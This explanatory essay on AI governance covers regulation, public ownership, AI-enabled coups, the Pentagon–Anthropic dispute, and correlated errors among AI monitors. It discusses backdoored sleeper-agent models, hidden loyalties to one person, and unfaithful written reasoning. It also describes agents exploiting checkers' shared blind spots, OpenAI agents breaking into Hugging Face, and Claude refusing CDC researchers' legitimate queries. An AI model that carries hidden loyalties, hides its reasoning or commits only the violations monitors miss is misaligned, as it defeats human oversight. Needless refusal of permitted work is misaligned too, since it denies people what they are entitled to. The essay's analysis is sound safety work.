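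Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt small companies. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies have also fought regulation, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it opposed a stricter Californian bill, which the governor vetoed. The charge that regulation favours large companies is therefore fairly persuasive against a licence that every developer would need, but weak against safety rules that apply only to the largest developers.

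### Public ownership

A government could also own a developer, or part of one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of building the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, mainly to keep it from China. Full ownership would let officials stop a training run directly. But the same officials would also control the technology and judge their own use of it, much as opponents of Fox's India bill had feared.

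Buying shares in a company does not necessarily give a government much control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. The government received no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most questions. Taxpayers will gain if Intel prospers, but the stake gives officials little power to restrain the company.

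A "golden share" does the reverse by giving its holder a veto over particular decisions without a large investment. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when it let a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel, and can now block certain plant closures and transfers of production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could require consent for the largest training runs. It would need careful design, because the president controls the veto at U.S. Steel, and a similar veto over AI developers would restrain the companies by giving one officeholder more power.

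The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that AI companies sell shares to people and governments around the world. Each company's home country would regulate it under agreed rules that protected foreign investors. Bostrom mainly argues that this would spread profits and influence more widely than a secret national project, while using existing forms of law and business. Other countries might also have less reason to race against a company if they owned part of it.

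But share ownership is a poor substitute for a vote. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2 per cent of its wealth, so if everyone bought shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would have about 2 per cent of the votes. Governments could help by buying shares for their citizens, but the citizens of an undemocratic country would have little say in how their government voted. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government to respect their rights in a crisis, when that government would be most tempted to take over the company. Bostrom's plan does more to share the benefits of AI than to stop a developer from doing something dangerous.

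### Rules written by the public

Developers have also asked the public what their models should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's ideas. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into written principles and trained a small model to follow them.

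About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. The experiment showed that ordinary people can write rules good enough to train a model on. All the participants were American, so it didn't test whether people in different countries would agree on the rules.

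Anthropic decided how to use the results. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer document to guide Claude, written by its own staff. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries in 2025, compared their views with its rules for ChatGPT and changed some of the rules, but it also decided for itself which changes to accept.

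Voters can sometimes force a binding referendum to overrule a legislature, but participants in these public input exercises could not require a company to adopt the result, or object when it later wrote something else. A developer could make public input binding by promising in its charter to follow a randomly chosen panel's decisions on certain questions, such as what a model may say about elections. Panels take weeks to meet and learn about a subject, so they are better suited to setting lasting rules than to responding to an alert during a test.

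## When AI replaces the officials, soldiers and staff who could refuse

OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, and South Korean officers helped defeat martial law in 2024 by carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Neither group had a formal say, but both had influence because the people in charge needed them. AI that could do their jobs would take that influence away.

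### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The three authors are mainly worried about AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. No such AI existed in 2025, but many researchers thought it could arrive within five or ten years.

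A plotter could make a coup more likely to go ahead by replacing commanders with AI. Suppose the coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, and that model also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but they do not all think alike.

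A leader might demand AI that obeys him, and a president, as commander-in-chief, has a respectable reason to insist that military robots follow his orders. If their makers train them to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. This danger arises only if AI can replace soldiers and officials entirely and governments have let it. Neither was true in late 2026. Claude reportedly played a part in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, but both operations still depended on large numbers of people.

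AI could also have a hidden loyalty, serving its official users until a particular person tells it to do something else. The head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI and have it build the same loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. Eventually the armed forces might buy a model that secretly obeyed him.

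Part of this is already possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But the researchers were working openly, and their rule was far simpler than loyalty to a person. Davidson and his co-authors thought in 2025 that an executive would struggle to build in such loyalty secretly, because it would take much technical work that colleagues might notice. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the research.

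The third danger is that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. For this to happen, one developer must pull well ahead of its rivals, and a handful of people must control its best models. No developer had such a lead in mid-2026, but access to the best models is already unequal. Developers use new models themselves before releasing them, and Forethought notes that an executive order gives parts of the US government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a month's head start means having AI that can finish tasks about 21 per cent longer, which is useful but nowhere near enough to overpower a country.

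Once armed forces rely on autonomous weapons, a plotter could misuse the chain of command, exploit a hidden loyalty or hack the weapons. Someone with exclusive access to very advanced AI could instead design and build new weapons in secret. A plotter would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest stayed out. Elected leaders could also use AI to find gaps in the constitution and write better propaganda, which could become a problem first because it requires no robots.

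### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose their influence without anyone planning a coup, breaking a law or giving protesters an obvious reason to act. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things and take part. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. Companies that profit from AI can then spend some of that money on influencing politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

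In "The Intelligence Curse" (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar problem. They compare AI to the oil that lets some governments do without taxpayers. In the 2024 financial year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, much of it from wages. A government that depends on taxing wages has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on schools and better-educated workers pay $15 billion more in tax, so the schools pay for themselves. If AI pushes wages down until the extra tax is only $3 billion, the government will keep the schools open only if it cares about the pupils or fears losing their parents' votes.

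Pensioners are a good counterexample. They do little paid work and do not serve in the army, but democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. People can therefore lose economic importance without losing political power, as long as elections still decide who governs. But elections decide this only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. If AI did those jobs under one leader's control, citizens who had also lost their economic importance could not fall back on a strike or tax revolt. The slower argument is fairly weak on its own but much stronger when combined with the argument about coups.

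### Reasons to doubt the argument

Governments may adopt AI too slowly for it to replace officials, soldiers and staff soon. AI agents still failed often on long tasks in late 2026, and armed forces have good reason to be cautious about weapons they cannot predict. Davidson and his co-authors reply that competition with a rival country could rush governments into adopting it. This is plausible in a war but less so in peacetime, when safety tests and budgets slow adoption.

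AI could replace people in surveillance sooner than in combat, because surveillance needs no robots. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informants for a population of about 16 million. Software that reads messages and picks out critics could do much of that work for far less money and without people who might have second thoughts.

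Laws still apply when officials use AI, and courts can still rule against those officials. But few rules deal specifically with AI. Forethought points out that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose models in the armed forces. Congress could write some into the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. Parliament had similar opportunities when the East India Company's charter came up for renewal.

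Competition between developers is a better reason for optimism. If several companies have similar AI, other people can use it to look for hidden loyalties, defend computers and expose a plot. Davidson and his co-authors agree that the danger is much greater with a single developer. Competition restrains a president less, because a president can buy from every developer.

AI might be easier to watch than people. A general can plan a coup over dinner and leave no record, but a computer can store every instruction an AI agent receives and everything it does. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can search these records for signs of trouble. But the written reasoning can be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter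 of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should trust the record of what an agent did more than the agent's explanation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Almost all of this was theoretical until 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the armed forces could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out many undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

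Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to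 make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential rather than a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the armed forces. The Pentagon still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

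In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each declaration in a different court, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | Defence procurement law (Title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
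| Early ruling | Blocked the ban in March | Left the ban in force in April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Does a supplier need a bad motive to count as a risk? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly tamper with Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything. She had written in March that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court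 Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

The Washington judges gave more weight to the war. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict. In September the majority held that Hegseth's fears were reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

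The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent. The refusal is a rather weak example, because the district court's order shows that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. But the majority's broader point is sound, since a developer does influence what its next model will refuse to do.

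On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December the request was still pending and the ban was in force.

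Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest public share sale ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts probably could not.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is democratic, because voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If every supplier could attach its own conditions, defence policy would depend partly on the opinions of a few executives. Other executives might use the same freedom for worse ends, or change their minds during a war. Commanders also need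 to know that their software will work, because a refusal during a battle could get people killed.

The Pentagon also says it does not want to do what Anthropic fears. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (WFMD). If so, the restrictions would have barely limited it, and removing them would have done little harm. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of limits than the two restrictions in the court's account of the negotiations.

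Anthropic's best argument is that a limit of "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and the law is out of date. For example, American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, in some cases without the warrant they would need to collect it themselves. Until recently, nobody could have read through it all. The officials who want to use AI this way are also the first to decide whether it is legal, often in secret. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Because the government can buy elsewhere, a company that refuses to sell a product for a particular purpose leaves the decision with the government.

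The government has the stronger claim to decide how the country fights, and it was entitled to stop buying Claude. But that does not justify punishing a supplier for refusing, because other suppliers will learn to hide their doubts. The surviving ban is narrower than the one Hegseth announced, since contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers, but it still gives any company that sells to the Pentagon a reason to avoid imposing restrictions.

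Congress could decide by law what the government may do to its own citizens, and the limits would then apply whichever company supplied the AI. Neither a company executive nor a defence secretary is the right person to settle this. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill under discussion in Congress in July would have barred the government from declaring an American company a supply chain risk for rejecting contract terms. That would protect a company that refuses, but would not itself limit surveillance or autonomous weapons.

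### Substitutes for people who refuse

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it could be trained to refuse illegal orders, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). An ordinary AI agent follows its user's instructions, but a law-following agent would put the law first, even if its user were the president. The rule would work like a soldier's duty to disobey a clearly unlawful command.

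AI that refuses unlawful orders may have to decide what is lawful before judges have ruled. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the president's conduct after he declared martial law, but a robot at the gates of parliament would have had minutes. If the robot relied on government lawyers, the leader could choose lawyers who agreed with him. If it relied on its own judgement, it might refuse lawful orders in an emergency. A leader with a large enough majority could also change the law first. Hitler's Enabling Act gave his decrees the form of law, so AI that followed the letter of the law might have obeyed them.

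Anthropic has tried a broader rule in the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide its model Claude. It tells Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic notes that people seeking such power have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account.

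A model that asks these questions could catch an abuse that is technically legal, which a rule about obeying the law would miss. But the answers depend more on the model's judgement, and people disagree about what is fair. A plotter could also divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, such as a list of addresses, a duty roster and a map of police stations. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Claude might be mistaken. A human official who refuses an order can also warn the public, which Claude would not do.

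A developer that trains its model to refuse could also lose its military business. The September ruling against Anthropic cited the company's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and a safeguard against coups is such a restriction. A government could avoid this conflict by requiring the safeguard in its own contracts, so that a model would count as unreliable if it lacked the safeguard. Forethought recommends this kind of requirement, along with tests by several independent groups of whether the model obeys it.

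Governments could also limit how many autonomous weapons one person can command. If 200 armed drones were enough to seize a capital, nobody would control more than 50, and larger operations would need approval from several commanders. The drones could be built to stop working outside a permitted area. These limits are more dependable than training AI to obey the law, because they don't require it to understand the law. But anyone who can change the settings can get around them. A president who could change the limit on drones would be no more bound by it than he is by the two-person rules for nuclear crews. A limit set by statute would be harder to remove than one in a Pentagon directive, and separate officials could hold the codes needed to change the settings.

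Records of what AI does are useful only if someone outside the chain of command can read them. Forethought suggests making the logs official federal records and having software report suspicious activity to judges or congressional committees. Many government contracts bar AI companies from keeping any data, so the companies could not show Congress what happened. President Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to coordinate their answers with it (Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*). A committee may therefore learn only what the president allows, and it may not ask at all if his party controls it.

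Courts can sometimes intervene. On 23 November 2026 a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve emails, text messages and drafts from Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology that includes Elon Musk. Three watchdog groups had sued under a law that requires many such panels to work in the open, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). They could sue because Congress had already passed that law and they knew the panel existed. Outside groups rarely know about secret uses of AI, so reports to judges or Congress would have to be automatic.

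The people who build AI are another possible check while companies still need them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although the dispute could have brought their own companies more business. Forethought suggests that AI researchers agree on uses they will not work on, much as the atomic scientists organised in 1945. Companies would have to listen because researchers are hard to replace today. Researchers should act soon, because they will lose this bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

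Buying AI from several suppliers would make it harder for a hidden loyalty in one company's AI to spread through a whole army. But it also makes it easier to get around a refusal, as Hegseth did when he told Anthropic that he had other suppliers. How easily a refusal can be bypassed depends on how the government combines the systems. If three models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that the order is blocked is 0.1 per cent when any one of them can carry it out, and about 27 per cent when all three must approve it.

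## Whether AI systems can check one another

Requiring three AI models to approve an order, instead of one, is a better safeguard only if their judgements are independent. Much the same condition applies to several proposals from 2026 that would divide power among AI systems, or between AI systems and people, as a constitution divides it among branches of government.

### A constitution for AI agents

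AI agents that belong to different people and companies have begun to trade and share work online. A shop's agent might hire a translation agent, which hires another to check the text, and no owner can see or command the whole chain. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes governing such agents through three branches: the agents write the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run exactly as written on a public ledger, so anyone can read them even though the agents' reasoning is hard to inspect.

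| Branch | What it can see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that write rules | How well agents have performed, but not the inner workings of a task | Proposals that lose the vote |
| Software that carries out rules | The terms of each contract, but not the debate behind it | Work that looks abnormal or breaks fixed limits |
| Human judges | The record of actions and votes | Any task or agent, by freezing it |

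A new rule needs at least five sponsors, and 60 per cent of the agents must take part in the vote. An automatic check then rejects the rule if, for example, it exceeds the budget or assigns one branch's work to another. Monitoring software compares each working agent's behaviour with that agent's usual pattern and can freeze the task without waiting for a person. A panel of at least five people then decides what happens next.

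Agents have no careers to lose, so the penalties fall on their owners, who must each put down a deposit. The deposit deters cheating if

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

Suppose an owner deposits $1,000 and forfeits half of it if caught cheating. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, cheating costs $200 on average, which deters anyone who would gain less than that. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the average cost is only $50. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how often the checkers notice a violation.

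Ruan and Zhang planned to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four sets of rules, ranging from no rules to the full constitution. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc. Their April 2026 paper gives no results from this experiment. They had completed only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. It suggested that the experiment was feasible, but not that the constitution works.

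The planned experiment also avoids some of the hardest problems. It replaces the human judges with a fixed set of decision rules, which will be more consistent than real people. It also assumes that the agents that run debates and turn decisions into contracts are trustworthy. Ruan and Zhang concede that nothing in the design would help if most of the rule-writing agents turned hostile and the human judges also failed. Ruan and Zhang both work for the NetX Foundation. An earlier paper on the same approach, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), describes NetX as building this kind of infrastructure, so they have an interest in its success.

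### AI as a fourth power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, states and companies. It counts a system as such a power if others must adapt to its decisions and cannot easily get around them. On this view, a bank that freezes an account flagged by a fraud-detection system is responding to another actor's decision. The paper does not claim that these systems are conscious or should have legal rights.

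Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues divide power into economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, accepted authority and physical force. AI already has considerable power of the two kinds that involve information. To keep the four actors in balance, they suggest letting communities veto local uses of AI and making AI's authority expire unless someone renews it. They would also create oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and might bar AI from deciding criminal sentences and asylum claims.

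These are mostly ways for people to check AI. The paper also lists ways AI checks the other three, but they include outpacing regulators, manipulating people's choices and displacing workers, which are pressures or harms rather than checks in Madison's sense.

Calling AI an actor could also let its owners escape blame, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave open who should be liable when it causes harm. But they explain well why a human has to answer for that harm. In 2020 the British government had to abandon an algorithm it had used to assign exam grades, which marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. Unlike an algorithm, a minister can explain such a decision, apologise or resign. The paper is purely conceptual, so it offers no evidence that its proposed balance would hold.

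### Judgement from outside

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a developer that judges its own system is not governing it, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. Even an internal checker that seemed flawless could not prove itself sound, because whatever corrupted the system might also corrupt the checker. Sawaf points out that courts, auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators are all separate from the bodies they judge.

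Those institutions work at human speed, while an AI agent can act in seconds. Sawaf therefore proposes a permanent layer between an AI system and its users. The layer would apply rules written by public authorities, checking each request before it reached the system and each answer or action before it took effect. The developer could not host or control the layer.

Sawaf proposes a design but does not test it. Whoever ran the layer could read and block everything people asked an AI system to do, so the layer would need strong checks of its own. He also counts any arrangement that cannot handle every kind of threat as a failure. That standard is too strict, since a developer's own filter is worth having if it stops most harmful requests.

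Moving the judge outside the system removes a conflict of interest, but the judge may still share the system's faults. If the judge uses a language model trained in much the same way as the one it judges, it could overlook the same violations.

### Three checkers with the same fault

Madison relied on the rival ambitions of officeholders to keep each branch of government in check. Copies of one AI model share their training and its faults, and they may lack the ambition to defend their own branch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together on the attack.

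Suppose three AI checkers examine every action an agent takes, and any one of them can block it. Each misses 10 per cent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that half the violations are of a kind on which the checkers share a fault, so that they all catch a violation or all miss it. For that half, three checkers are no better than one:

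Chance that all three miss = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505

About 5 per cent of violations now get through, or 505 out of 10,000. Adding seven more checkers with the same fault would hardly help, because that fault alone would still let 5 per cent through.

Even this assumes that violations occur at random. An agent that learned which violations the checkers overlook could commit only those, and nearly all of them would succeed.

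For valuable tasks, AgentCity has several agents do the same work and compares their results. Ruan and Zhang recognise that if all the agents run on one model, they may make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss. The model's supplier could also influence every agent, however carefully the constitution divided their roles. Ruan and Zhang recommend using models from several suppliers, but that helps only if those models fail in different ways.

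### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Models whose errors are independent may therefore become harder to find as models improve.

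Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead models that have little else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and compared each pair with the wrong answers that the other 36 gave to the same questions. On average, pairs still made the same mistakes more often than chance would explain.

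Tieman and Markou also measured how differently the models write, using a file-compression program that exploits patterns two texts have in common. The excess of shared errors was 48 per cent lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference, so reading their answers would be a poor way to choose independent checkers. The study did not test whether a panel of very different models catches more mistakes.

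Models that judge other models' work are closer to the checkers in these proposals. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten such judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training run did not remove the errors the judges shared. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2 and 2.5 independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

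A standard statistical formula shows why large panels disappoint:

Independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation between judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If it is 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth about 4.8, and no panel is worth more than 5.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared faults, because two excellent forecasters would give similar odds and so be wrong by similar amounts. GPT-4o is also an old model.

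None of these studies measured how well AI systems catch an agent breaking rules, so the shared half in the example is an assumption. But they all found that different models share many errors, so anyone who relies on the 0.1 per cent figure should have to show that their checkers are an exception.

### Making checkers more independent

Using models from different developers helps only a little by itself. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on one set of questions and 2 points on the other. Different training data might help more, but developers draw on much of the same public text, and some train their models on other models' answers.

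Giving the checkers different information may be easier. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. One checker reads the agent's explanation for each payment, another sees only the bank records, and a third asks suppliers whether they sent the bill. A convincing lie might fool the checker that reads explanations, but the other two would never see it. If such differences cut the shared part of the risk from a half to a tenth, the proportion of violations missed by all three checkers would fall from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

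Some checkers need not be language models. A program that refuses every payment above $10,000 does not have to understand the agent's reasons, so a clever argument cannot mislead it. People also tend to overlook different things than machines do, unless they habitually accept the machine's recommendations.

The owner of the checking system matters mainly because some owners have more reason than others to look for faults. A company that sells an agent may prefer not to hear about its faults, whereas an insurer that pays for the damage the agent causes wants to know about them. A rival developer would also look hard for faults, but it might exaggerate them.

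Independence also has drawbacks. Three independent checkers that each miss 30 per cent of violations together miss 2.7 per cent, so a single checker that misses 1 per cent catches more. If each checker also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of acceptable actions, the three together block nearly 6 per cent of them.

Developers and regulators could measure shared faults by planting violations and counting how many all the checkers miss. Suppose each of three checkers misses about 100 out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three should miss the same violation only about once. If they all miss the same 50, they are much less useful together than you would expect from their separate scores.

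### Acting on what the checkers find

Detecting a violation doesn't stop it unless someone acts, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert. AgentCity's automatic freeze avoids that delay, but it applies only to work that passes through the system's contracts. The software can withhold payment and take an owner's deposit, but the agent can carry on outside the system on its owner's computers. Ruan and Zhang admit that an owner willing to lose money can keep misbehaving until someone detects it. Stopping such an agent requires control of the computers it runs on or legal authority over its owner.

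AI checkers could be allowed to shut down other AI systems without human approval. They would act faster than people, but they would sometimes be wrong, and whoever controlled them could disable a rival's systems. It would be safer to let the checkers pause an action briefly and have people decide whether it should resume. If those people work for the company whose agent is under suspicion, the company still has the final say, even with three independent checkers.
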